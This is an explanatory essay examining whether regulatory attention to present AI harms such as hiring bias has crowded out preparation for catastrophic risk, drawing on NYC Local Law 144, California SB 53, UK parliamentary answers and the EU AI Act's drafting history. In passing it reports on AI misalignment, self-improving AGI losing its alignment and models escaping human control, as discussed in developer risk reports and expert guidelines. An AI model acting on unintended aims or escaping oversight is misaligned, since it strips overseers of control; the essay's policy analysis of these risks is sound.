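# The claim that focusing on present AI harms crowds out preparation for catastrophic AI risk

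## What does the claim say, and what would prove it?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) deal with two sorts of danger. AI systems already do damage, for instance when hiring software turns down qualified women or a fraudster clones a relative's voice. More capable systems might help someone make a biological weapon, or escape their developers' control. The crowding-out claim is that attention to the damage AI does now has reduced preparation for the catastrophes it might cause. Its proponents say legislators and regulators spent their effort on fairness and consumer protection, wrote laws to suit those problems, and left the most capable models with too little oversight.

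Someone can accept all of this and still think that hiring discrimination matters a great deal. The claim is that work on present harms reduced preparation for catastrophic risk, and that causal link is much harder to show than a gap in the law.

### A hiring law and a frontier-model law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 is an example of a law against harms AI does now. Employers may not use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. At a minimum, the auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in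 the city about the tool ten business days before using it. These duties fall on the employer, not the company that built the software. The law doesn't require employers to act if the audit finds a large gap, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *NYC Local Law 144* (2021), sets small fines of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, with each day of unlawful use counted separately.

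California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, instead covers broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). If the developer of such a model has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, it must publish a framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, including expert-level help in making a biological weapon, and what it does when it finds them. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

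Like the hiring law, SB 53 is mostly about disclosure. The developer has to follow a framework that it writes itself. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that California law sets no safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

Present harms are those AI systems already cause, such as discrimination in hiring or credit, fraud, privacy violations and deepfakes. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) calls much the same group "social harms". Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage from AI, either through misuse in a biological, chemical or cyber attack or through loss of human control. California's SB 53 sets the minimum at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A frontier model is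 one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because which models qualify changes, the law's computing threshold is only a proxy, and a state agency must review it every year.

Extinction is the extreme case of catastrophic risk. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that both critics and proponents use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. The difference matters for policy because an attack that kills sixty people would meet California's definition of catastrophic risk, so someone who finds extinction far-fetched can still support a law like SB 53.

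Present harms and catastrophic risks sometimes differ only in scale. SB 53's list of catastrophic risks includes theft by false pretences, if a model commits it without meaningful human oversight and the losses exceed a billion dollars. A chatbot that cheats one pensioner out of her savings causes a present harm in the same way.

Local Law 144 is a use-based rule, which applies because of how someone uses an AI system. Under the city's guidance, an employer needs an audit if it scores applicants with a tool, but not if it uses the same tool to search a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply. SB 53 is a model-based rule, which applies because of properties of the model itself, such as its capabilities or the computation used to train it. When Newsom signed the bill, MultiState (2025), a firm that follows state legislation, highlighted that it puts duties on developers such as OpenAI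 and Google instead of on the businesses that use their tools. New York and Illinois now have frontier-model laws as well, as the American Enterprise Institute records in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU AI Act contains both kinds of rule. It lists recruitment software among its high-risk uses and sets separate duties for general-purpose models.

Each kind of rule misses things that the other covers. Software that ranks résumés can run on a model far too small to reach 10^26 operations, so SB 53 does not protect an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, notes in *The EU AI Act* that a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and that hundreds of specialised products may rely on it even though their makers have little control over how it behaves. Use-based rules therefore put the burden on companies that cannot fix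 the underlying problem. They may also miss internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model within its own organisation, before or without release. SB 53 expressly covers this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments of their internal use.

### Why the question is live

This matters largely because frontier models may be capable of serious harm, as developers' own reports from 2026 suggest. On 7 August OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. Critical is a threshold in the company's own safety policy, and by 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met it, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can, given suitable tools and access,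 find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. The company judged its safeguards good enough for release, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch of GPT-6 Astra two days later.

Its competitor Anthropic devotes much of its August *Risk Report* (2026) to misalignment, meaning a model that acts on aims its developer did not intend. For several forms of misalignment, the company argues that catastrophic harm is more likely to come from its own internal use of its models than from customers' use, though it expects its precautions to work in most such cases. If Anthropic is right, rules that apply to products on the market do not cover the more likely source of these harms.

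Biology is a concern too. In September, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*, 2026). *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's documentation for its newer GPT-6.2 gives about fifteen pages to biological capabilities, including a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own.

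The companies set these thresholds and judged for themselves whether their models met them, and reaching a capability threshold does not mean a catastrophe will follow. Still, a legislator who asks whether the law covers such models is no longer asking about a distant future.

### The opposite complaint, and three versions of this one

The better-known complaint about AI policy is the reverse, that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from harms AI does now. Proponents of this "distraction argument" add that such talk suits technology companies, which can pose as responsible while they go on causing those harms. Swoboda and colleagues trace the argument through a 2023 editorial in *Nature* and the remarks of critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, and conclude that the evidence for it is thin. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned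 for a pause in AI development, so they are not neutral. But their main objection is sound. Attention and resources are not always zero-sum, and concern about one kind of risk can increase concern about another. The same objection applies to the crowding-out claim, and its supporters need to answer it.

The proof required depends on how strong the claim is. The weak version is that some effort went to present harms that could have gone to frontier risk. This is almost certainly true somewhere, since any official who spent a month on hiring software could have spent it on something else. It matters only if the amount of effort was large, and the evidence for that would be staff lists, budgets and legislative calendars.

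The middle version is about the form of laws. According to this version, legislators wrote use-based rules that fit frontier models badly because they had hiring, credit and policing in mind. This could happen without any shortage of time or money, since a parliament with unlimited staff could still write the wrong sort of law if it started from the wrong examples. Drafts and negotiating records could support this version if they show that the choice of examples led to the choice of form. They might instead show that drafters followed product-safety law, which already sorted goods by their intended purpose. Drafters who started before general-purpose models were in wide use had little reason to depart from that approach.

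The strong version of the claim is that frontier risks are under-addressed today because of the focus on present harms. Proving it requires showing both that these risks are under-addressed and that the focus on present harms is the reason. Evidence that they are under-addressed does not show why, and industry lobbying is an obvious rival explanation. CFG reports strong lobbying in Europe against any model-level regulation.

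Colorado's experience is another reason to be cautious about the claim. The state's 2024 AI Act addressed discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it was clearly a present-harm law. In May 2026, with lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department pending, Colorado replaced it with a notice-based law, which the privacy group EPIC says drops important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). If companies and federal officials are opposing both present-harm and catastrophic-risk laws, it makes little sense to blame the weakness of one kind on the success of the other.

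### When does one bill displace another?

Work on present harms literally crowds out preparation for catastrophic risk only if it uses up something that preparation needed. This requires three conditions. Both efforts must draw on the same resource, such as floor time in a legislature, committee staff or an enforcement budget. That resource must be scarce enough that using it on present harms leaves too little for catastrophic risk. And there must be a realistic chance that the resource would otherwise have gone to catastrophic risk rather than to an unrelated issue such as tax reform.

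The conditions are easier to see in an invented legislature that has time for ten bills a session. Its leaders rank all the bills that are ready for a vote and take the top ten. A bill on bias in hiring software is sixth.

Suppose first that only eight bills are ready, including the hiring bill and a frontier-model bill. Both get a vote, and the hiring bill displaces nothing because two slots are still empty.

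Now suppose that fourteen bills are ready and the frontier bill is eleventh in line, one place too low to get a vote. Without the hiring bill, it would have been tenth and had its vote, so the hiring bill displaced it. But if the frontier bill had been thirteenth, removing the hiring bill would have moved it only to twelfth, and the eleventh bill would have taken the free slot. The hiring bill would then have made no difference to frontier risk, even though the session was just as crowded.

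The answer can change again when we count several bills together. If three of the top ten bills dealt with present harms, removing all three would move the frontier bill from thirteenth to tenth, while removing only one would move it to twelfth. The three bills therefore displaced it together, though none did so alone. In general, if the frontier bill is in place *r* and *n* present-harm bills rank above it, those bills together displace it exactly when *r* is greater than 10 and *r* − *n* is 10 or less. Showing that no single present-harm bill displaced the frontier bill therefore doesn't refute the claim about all of them.

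In practice, nobody outside the leadership sees the list. An observer might estimate a 30% chance that the frontier bill was eleventh on the list, and expect the hiring bill to have made no difference otherwise. On that estimate, the hiring bill reduced the expected number of votes on frontier bills by 0.3. If half of the frontier bills that reach a vote become law, it reduced the expected number of frontier laws by 0.15.

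The hiring bill can also help the frontier bill. Suppose the frontier bill would have ranked twelfth, but hearings on the hiring bill taught members enough about AI that they moved it up to tenth, and it passed. Without the hiring bill, members would not have learned this. The frontier bill would have gained only the one place the hiring bill left empty, finished eleventh, and failed. Swoboda and colleagues' point about zero-sum thinking allows for this case.

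Real legislatures do not have a fixed ten slots for bills, and California's seems to have room for a great many. Lawyers at WilmerHale report in Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) that it passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on 31 August, the last day of its session, so floor votes were evidently not scarce there. Expert labour may be scarce, though. Moses repeats another writer's estimate, without checking it, that the equivalent of only 15 full-time people work on AI safety legislation in the state. Even if the estimate is right, a hiring bill would use up those people's time only if they had to work on it too. The legislative aides whom both groups of advocates need to persuade are more likely to be a shared resource, but we would need a record of their hours to show whether they ever had too little time for both.

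## Who makes the claim, and how is crowding out supposed to happen?

### The City Journal argument

One of the fullest statements of the crowding-out claim is City Journal's *Europe Blunders on AI* (2024), a magazine article published the month the European Parliament approved the EU AI Act. It criticizes the Act for doing surprisingly little about the most catastrophic AI risks and concentrating on bias and discrimination. The Act classes résumé-filtering software as high-risk, alongside medical devices and critical infrastructure, where a fault could kill someone. Before companies in any of these fields can sell their systems, they must produce detailed documentation and set up a formal quality management system, among other strict duties. The article accepts that such duties might suit a model that can design biological weapons, but argues that existing discrimination law is enough for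 recruitment software, because an employer who discriminates does the same wrong with or without a computer.

On this view, a better law would focus narrowly on preventing catastrophe and would oversee the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as people. Broader rules could wait until the technology's direction is clearer.

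The article is less hostile to the Act than its title suggests. Late in the negotiations, EU legislators added duties for general-purpose models, and the largest models must also undergo adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. City Journal calls this the Act's most reasonable and best-targeted provision and recommends that the United States pass a similar law. But it warns that developers of general-purpose models may still fall under the high-risk rules, because a chatbot can also score résumés. American companies might then delay their European releases, which would also delay Europe's access to defensive uses of AI.

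This praise weakens the causal claim. Legislators had spent years on a law about uses of AI, yet they added rules for the most powerful models in the last months, after critics pointed out the gap. The article also offers timing as another possible explanation, since the law's basic approach dates from well before ChatGPT.

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, publishes City Journal, and the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, lists the article among its commentary. Free-market think tanks would probably object to paperwork for recruitment software even if nobody worried about an AI catastrophe. This is a reason to want evidence from elsewhere, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

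### An accusation that safety researchers rarely make

Researchers who work on catastrophic risk have long quarrelled with the field of AI ethics, which deals mostly with present harms. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, expected each side to accuse the other of taking its attention and resources, but found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. The safety researchers he talked to almost never resented ethicists' work, but they were annoyed at being told to stop talking about extinction.

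Häggström gives two partial exceptions. One is a snide remark from 2020 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of AI safety. The other is a statement by Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI scientist, that a digital intelligence replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. But Hinton added in the same sentence that bias and discrimination are happening now and that people need to confront them urgently. Häggström accuses Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of the safety field, of quoting Hinton without those last fourteen words.

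Häggström, a mathematician, says openly that his own work is mostly on the safety side, and he bases his finding on reading and conversation, not a systematic count. He does not mention the City Journal article published three months earlier, which did call for broader AI rules to wait. Still, the imbalance seems to have lasted. In September 2025 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch published a position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, in which Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) use the subtitle to tell readers not to focus on AGI. No safety organisation seems to have published a comparable paper asking people to stop working on discrimination.

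The philosopher Huw Price holds a view closer to the usual one among people who take catastrophe seriously. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should pay attention to it. That supports more work on AI catastrophe, but Price also says that governing AI with an eye to only one kind of risk, whichever it is, would be like tying one hand behind our back.

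The fact that few people make this accusation is weak evidence that it is false. Present harms could crowd catastrophic risk out of a parliament's timetable without anyone in AI safety noticing, and safety researchers who want ethicists as allies have a reason to keep quiet. Häggström himself wants the two camps to unite against "accelerationists", who think that excessive caution about AI is the main danger.

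Like Swoboda and colleagues, he points out that attention is not always zero-sum, so growth in one field may enlarge the other. Suppose each field starts with 50 researchers, and a scandal over biased software attracts 30 more, 25 to bias and 5 to catastrophe. The catastrophe field's share falls from half to about 42%, even though it has gained five people. A falling share therefore does not show crowding out. As Häggström describes them, the two studies he cites on this question are about how concern about catastrophe affects work on present harms, which is the reverse of the effect claimed here.

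### Three kinds of claimant

Statements from 2025 and 2026 come from people with quite different aims, and not all of them would welcome a frontier-model law.

Some people who make the claim are worried about catastrophe. The clearest case is Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). In *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), he complains that most decision-makers are "busy regulating bias and deepfakes" while companies race towards systems more capable than humans. His organisation reviewed 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance and found that about 7% raised something like loss of control and under 1% explicitly discussed extinction or similar outcomes. He adds that child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda at the latest G7 summit, and that the ministers' declaration mentioned cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction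 but not loss of control.

These figures show neglect, but not what caused it. Most of Segerie's explanations have nothing to do with bias or deepfakes. He says that many officials have never had a conversation about losing control of AI, and that safety organisations play down their real worries in public. CeSIA itself removed the page about risks from its website. He also cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had 84 of the European Commission's 97 senior meetings on AI in 2023. He says that bias and deepfakes matter, and warns readers to discount his views because his organisation does the kind of advocacy he recommends.

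The experience of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, fits this explanation better than crowding out. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that some people advised the group to work on "current issues" instead. It ignored the advice, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and won the support of 112 for its campaign for binding rules. The group is reporting its own success, and a politician risks little by signing a statement. But if present harms had taken up these lawmakers' attention, ControlAI should have found it harder to meet them and win their support.

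Public demand may also be weak because the risk of extinction moves few people to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a March 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults in which the research group Social Change Lab compared how willing different AI harms made people to act. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100. If that result holds more widely, politicians may hear little about extinction from voters for this reason.

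A second group opposes anti-discrimination rules for AI whether or not they crowd out preparation for catastrophic risk. The Critic's *The EU's approach to AI is an embarrassment*, subtitled "Diversity dogma is turning Europe's AI dreams into a nightmare", contrasts European regulation with a $500 billion American investment in AI. It complains that Europe is falling behind, a problem that a strict law on frontier models would do little to fix. The American Enterprise Institute likewise objects to Colorado's original discrimination law and similar rules because they will put people off using AI and favour large organisations over start-ups (*The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*). This objection is about adoption and competition, so it doesn't support the crowding-out claim. City Journal belongs partly in this group, but it also describes the frontier oversight it would prefer. Dean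 Ball, a policy writer who has criticised mandatory impact assessments for AI, is also hard to place. According to Segerie, he takes superintelligence fairly seriously but prefers light regulation because early rules may lock in mistakes.

The third group blames industry. The physicist Max Tegmark, for example, blamed industry lobbying for a turn away from the gravest risks at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. On this account, companies are happy to talk about present harms because it keeps stricter rules on their most powerful models off the agenda. Loi and colleagues say nearly the opposite, that talk of extinction suits companies because it does not threaten their current business. Both could be right about different companies at different times. But since either kind of talk can be said to suit industry, a plausible motive proves very little. Supporting the claim would require evidence that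 a company used talk of present harms to oppose a particular rule on frontier models.

### Four routes through laws and institutions

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into steps, which apply just as well to the reverse claim that focusing on present harms crowds out preparation for catastrophe. For that claim to be true, politicians must be focused on present harms, the attention given to those harms must have caused that focus, and the focus must take something away from work on catastrophe. The last step could happen in five main ways, four through laws and institutions and the fifth through what people believe.

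In the middle version of the claim, a focus on hiring and credit affected the form of the law by leading to use-based rules. Martens (2024), in *The European Union AI Act*, reports that one of the Act's architects in the European Parliament thinks its mixture of product safety and fundamental rights does not suit AI models. The legal scholars Almada and Petit also see trouble in combining these two traditions. They discuss three possible sources: law moves more slowly than technology, regulators see a technology from a particular perspective, and institutions tend to carry on as they started. Attention to present harms could shape how regulators see AI, but slow lawmaking and institutional habit could produce the same poor fit without it.

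If the focus on present harms shaped the law, negotiating papers should show people rejecting model-based rules because those rules did not fit a law about hiring or credit. A legislature that started with concerns about discrimination and still wrote good model-based rules would count against this explanation.

It is easier to check whether present harms are using up regulators' limited capacity. If they are, managers should be moving specialists from frontier models to consumer complaints, or safety evaluations should be running late because the people who could do them are working on present harms. Separate teams with separate budgets would be evidence against crowding out, as would vacancies that exist only because companies pay better. One early sign from Brussels points away from crowding out. *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (Bertuzzi,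 2026) reports that many officials in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office have links to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common, and that this agenda has growing influence there. The piece is a commentary, though, and influence within one unit doesn't mean there are enough staff.

Opponents can also use present harms as an argument against a bill on frontier AI, for instance by saying it ignores people AI is already hurting. This crowds out preparation only if the argument influences someone who can decide the bill's fate. The best evidence would be a governor or committee chair who gave it as a reason for opposing the bill, especially in private papers not written to please anyone. It would count against this route if those officials cared mainly about costs or competition with China, or if they responded by adding protections against present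 harms and passing the bill.

Frontier bills can lose natural supporters in other ways. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, is puzzled by writers who agree that AI could kill thousands or millions of people and that targeted regulation is necessary, yet oppose the targeted bills that legislators introduce. If a bill fails because such people want a better one, concern about present harms such as hiring discrimination did not cause the failure.

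The fourth way crowding out could happen is through a broader meaning of "AI safety". If "safety" comes to include every harm from AI, a government can set up a safety body, spend its budget on addressing biased software and claim to have dealt with the subject. Yudkowsky has complained about how the word's meaning has changed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against any sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms, so they would not see a wider meaning as a loss in itself. The crowding-out claim depends on whether money and staff moved away from work on catastrophic risk after the meaning widened. If budgets for testing dangerous capabilities kept growing, the wider meaning did little damage.

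The other worry is politicisation. City Journal warned that exporting the EU's approach could make Americans confuse rules about bias with AI safety and split along party lines over both. If that happened, we would expect politicians who dislike diversity policies to start opposing frontier rules and to give bias as the reason. Some evidence points against a clean party split. Segerie counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and mentions a bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would make developers submit frontier systems for evaluation before deployment.

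Priorities other than fairness can also displace safety. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that the G7's 2025 statement on AI concentrates on prosperity and does not contain the word "safety". The focus on economic growth is the more likely reason for that omission.

### Does existing regulation give false reassurance?

The remaining possibility is that rules on present harms make people think AI is already under control. A voter or minister who believes this will see less need for a law on frontier models, even if the existing rules are about hiring or privacy. Loose language could encourage this mistake. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI, and that the media call all of them "AI legislation".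 Someone who hears only the total can't tell how many of the laws deal with frontier models.

If rules on present harms give false reassurance, we would expect officials to cite those rules when asked about catastrophe, and people who are told about the rules to become less supportive of a frontier AI law. The idea would be less plausible if officials cited the rules but still prepared for catastrophe, or if they had other reasons for not legislating.

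In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament have been pressing the government for the AI legislation they expected from it. Its standard reply is that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". The phrase appears in a written answer of 1 September (UK Parliament, 2025), and the minister Kanishka Narayan repeated it in November when he told an MP that existing rules already regulate AI. Five days later he answered a question about what framework covers AI systems that can develop and modify their own programming. He listed data protection, competition, equality and sectoral rules, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). None of these laws was written with self-modifying AI in mind. He also mentioned the government's AI Security Institute, which studies frontier models.

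A 2026 Commons exchange, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, followed a similar pattern. Narayan was asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, given warnings that AI could pose risks on a par with nuclear weapons. He began with point-of-use regulation, then discussed new powers over chatbots and illegal content, and mentioned the AI Security Institute third. Minutes earlier, answering a general question about responsible AI, he had put the institute first. Rules on illegal chatbot content did little to answer a question about extinction, though binding rules were a natural reply to the MP's complaint that the institute's arrangements were voluntary. In the Lords, a peer who asked for a timetable for legislation on superintelligence also got an answer about existing regulators.

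So ministers do reply to questions about catastrophe by citing rules made for other problems, but it is less clear that those rules have reassured them. In another written answer, the same government says that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously". It also says the institute is studying whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or could escape human control, which is some preparation, even if it is not a law.

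Ministers also have other reasons for not acting. When the Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence in January 2026, the minister mentioned regulation at the point of use. But Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, reports that the government opposed a moratorium by arguing that Britain would be safest as a global leader in developing and deploying AI. A government with that ambition might well avoid a strict frontier law even if it had no rules on present harms to cite.

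Most of the laws in these answers also don't fit the crowding-out claim, because data protection, competition and equality law apply to businesses generally and owe little to recent campaigns about AI. The new chatbot powers are a better example, but nothing in the exchange suggests that they replaced a frontier bill. Segerie describes a different false reassurance among the policymakers he meets, the belief that the companies building AI must know how to make it safe.

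No survey, experiment or voting record seems to show that rules on present harms have made anyone less willing to support a frontier law. A survey could test this fairly cheaply by telling a random half of respondents about existing AI rules, then asking everyone whether they want new ones for the most capable models. For now, the idea that existing rules falsely reassure ministers and voters is a reasonable guess, supported only by some evasive parliamentary answers.

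## Why did the first draft of the EU AI Act leave out general-purpose models?

The history of the EU AI Act is the best available test of whether attention to present harms led lawmakers to write the wrong kind of law. The European Commission's draft, proposed in April 2021, set rules for high-risk uses of AI. It left out companies that build general-purpose models, unless they adapted a model for one of those uses themselves. Negotiators did not agree on duties for these companies until December 2023.

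### The expert group and its section on long-term risks

Before drafting a law, the Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 to advise it. The group had 52 members, and its first task was to write non-binding ethics guidelines. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published that December, listed five critical concerns. Four were about things that companies and governments were already doing or developing: identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, scoring citizens, and autonomous weapons. The fifth, in section 5.5, was "potential longer-term concerns".

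Section 5.5 accepts that all AI at the time was limited to particular domains. It gives three examples that seemed to belong to the very distant future: artificial consciousness, AI systems that reach and act on their own moral judgements, and AGI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. A footnote explains that an AGI building ever more powerful successors might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had carefully put them in, because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived the process. The draft says that the probability may be very low but the harm very high, and recommends spending resources to reduce the uncertainty.

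A note above the section calls it "highly controversial" among the members, who had not agreed on how far these possibilities were a concern. They hadn't agreed on the other four areas either, but the draft mentions only "lively discussions" about those.

The final version of April 2019 no longer included the section. Only a footnote remained, according to Klöver and Fanta's article *No red lines*, which AlgorithmWatch published in English. The footnote said that some members thought superintelligence and artificial consciousness could be long-term risks, while many others considered this unrealistic.

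Klöver and Fanta describe two deletions, each sought by different people. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were responsible for drawing up "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring and automated facial recognition. Metzinger said that industry members pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. Of the 52 experts, 26 came from industry, 23 of them from companies such as Google, Airbus and IBM and the rest from lobbying associations. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC particularly blamed the head of the technology lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

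Two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, opposed the section on long-term risks. Klöver and Fanta report that both threatened to leave the group if the section stayed in.

This is the nearest thing in the European record to ethicists pushing catastrophic risk off the agenda. But the reported objection was that the section went too far, and the surviving footnote suggests that many members found the scenarios unrealistic. People who think self-improving AI is science fiction will want it left out of official guidelines whether or not the guidelines also cover bias. Nothing in the article suggests that Dignum or Floridi complained about attention lost to discrimination. The group also weakened its treatment of present harms. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019) quotes Metzinger's complaint that the process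 had destroyed the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. Häggström had worked with Metzinger on text that the group didn't use, so he shared the disappointment.

The deletion probably had little effect on the law. Section 5.5 proposed research into distant possibilities, not duties on companies that train models. The Commission also doesn't seem to have relied much on the group. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, complain that the Commission wrote its next policy paper without the group's direct input and that members had to read about it in the press.

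### Why the Commission regulated uses

That policy paper was the White Paper on AI of February 2020, which set out the approach the Act later followed. Its central test, which Boine and Rolnick (2023) quote in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, treated an application as generally high-risk if both its sector and its intended use involved significant risks. The April 2021 proposal turned this test into a list of uses. Boine and Rolnick divide the list into 21 entries and classify 18 as helping to decide whether someone gets a critical service or can exercise a right. The list includes recruitment, credit scoring, welfare claims and asylum applications.

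Suppose a company trains a language model and sells access to it without stating a purpose, and another firm uses it to build software that ranks job applicants. Under the 2021 draft, the software is a high-risk system, so the second firm must meet the Act's requirements, while the company that trained the model has no obligations. If a customer asks the same model for help making a pathogen, the model still doesn't count as a high-risk system, because making a pathogen is not a listed use.

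The Commission at first saw no need even to define general-purpose AI, "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to minutes of meetings in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. Schyns (2023) cites these minutes in *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, a report for Corporate Europe Observatory. They are the most direct evidence of why the first draft left these models out, but they don't explain why the Commission chose to regulate uses.

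Boine and Rolnick give the best evidence that concern about bias was one reason the draft left out general-purpose models. In April 2018 the Commission defined AI as systems that analyse their environment and take actions "with some degree of autonomy". Three years later, the proposed Act defined it as software that produces outputs such as predictions or recommendations for "human-defined objectives". They argue that scandals over fairly simple statistical tools changed what people meant by AI in between. The most famous scandal involved COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found in 2016 that it was biased against Black defendants. Boine and Rolnick searched Google Scholar and found 2,190 works from 2017 to 2020 that mention COMPAS, ProPublica and bias.

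The White Paper gives few concrete examples of harm. They include bias in software that predicts reoffending and racial bias in facial recognition, for which the Commission cited research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. If AI is a statistical tool that informs decisions about defendants or job applicants, it makes sense to judge its danger by the stakes of those decisions, but this makes much less sense for a model that can both write computer code and explain chemistry.

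This is good evidence that the bias debate influenced the Commission, though Boine and Rolnick infer that influence from published documents and the public discussion, not internal papers. The evidence doesn't show that anyone at the Commission considered a rule on models and dropped it because of the bias debate.

Product-safety law would have led to much the same omission. The Act's main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise rules for goods sold across the single market. Under product-safety law, safety requirements depend on what a product is for. Boine and Rolnick give the example of geotextiles, fabrics used to drain or reinforce ground, which must meet one standard for roads and a different one for dams.

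The 2021 draft applied the same idea to software. A system's intended purpose affected whether it was high-risk, how accurate it had to be and how long the provider had to keep records. Testing did not need to "go beyond what is necessary to achieve that purpose". Boine and Rolnick suggest that a check for bias against protected groups might be enough for software that sorts résumés. The rule doesn't specify what to test in a model with no particular purpose.

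If the Commission had worried only about physical accidents in 2020, such as crashes by self-driving cars and mistakes by medical robots, it would not have listed hiring and credit. But it would still have been writing a product-safety law, which would have started from intended purpose and so left out models without one. Product-safety law therefore better explains why the Commission wrote a list of uses at all, though the bias debate explains much of what was on it.

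Product-safety law made it easier to regulate AI by use, but it didn't rule out duties on models. The final Act includes such duties, and *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) notes that it kept Article 114 as its main legal basis. The Commission could have proposed such duties in 2021 if it had been seriously worried about powerful models.

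The White Paper came out four months before OpenAI's GPT-3, one of the best language models of its time, so the Commission can hardly be blamed for not anticipating such models then. The proposal came ten months after GPT-3, and Boine and Rolnick think that by then the Commission should have noticed that more and more systems had no intended purpose. They attribute its failure to change course to path dependence, the tendency of earlier decisions to shape later ones. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told NBC Washington that even before ChatGPT, the draft would have exempted many kinds of AI.

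Politicians felt very little pressure over GPT-3. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The draft's timing therefore explains why hardly anyone outside the field would have complained in 2021 that it omitted general-purpose models, but not why the Commission's own experts left them out.

### How general-purpose models got into the Act

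Uuk (2026) says in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute and others warned in the August 2021 consultation that the draft did not address general-purpose AI. Uuk runs the institute's European policy work, so he has an interest in showing that it was right early, but the Council's papers support his chronology. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, the Council, then under Slovenia's presidency, introduced the idea of general-purpose AI in its first compromise text.

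France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and proposed actual requirements for general-purpose AI. They were lighter than those for high-risk systems, and developers would have checked their own compliance. The Commission now agreed that the Act should cover general-purpose systems. According to the minutes Schyns obtained, the proposal caused considerable debate in May, with some governments welcoming it and others insisting that general-purpose AI should "not be covered by the regulation".

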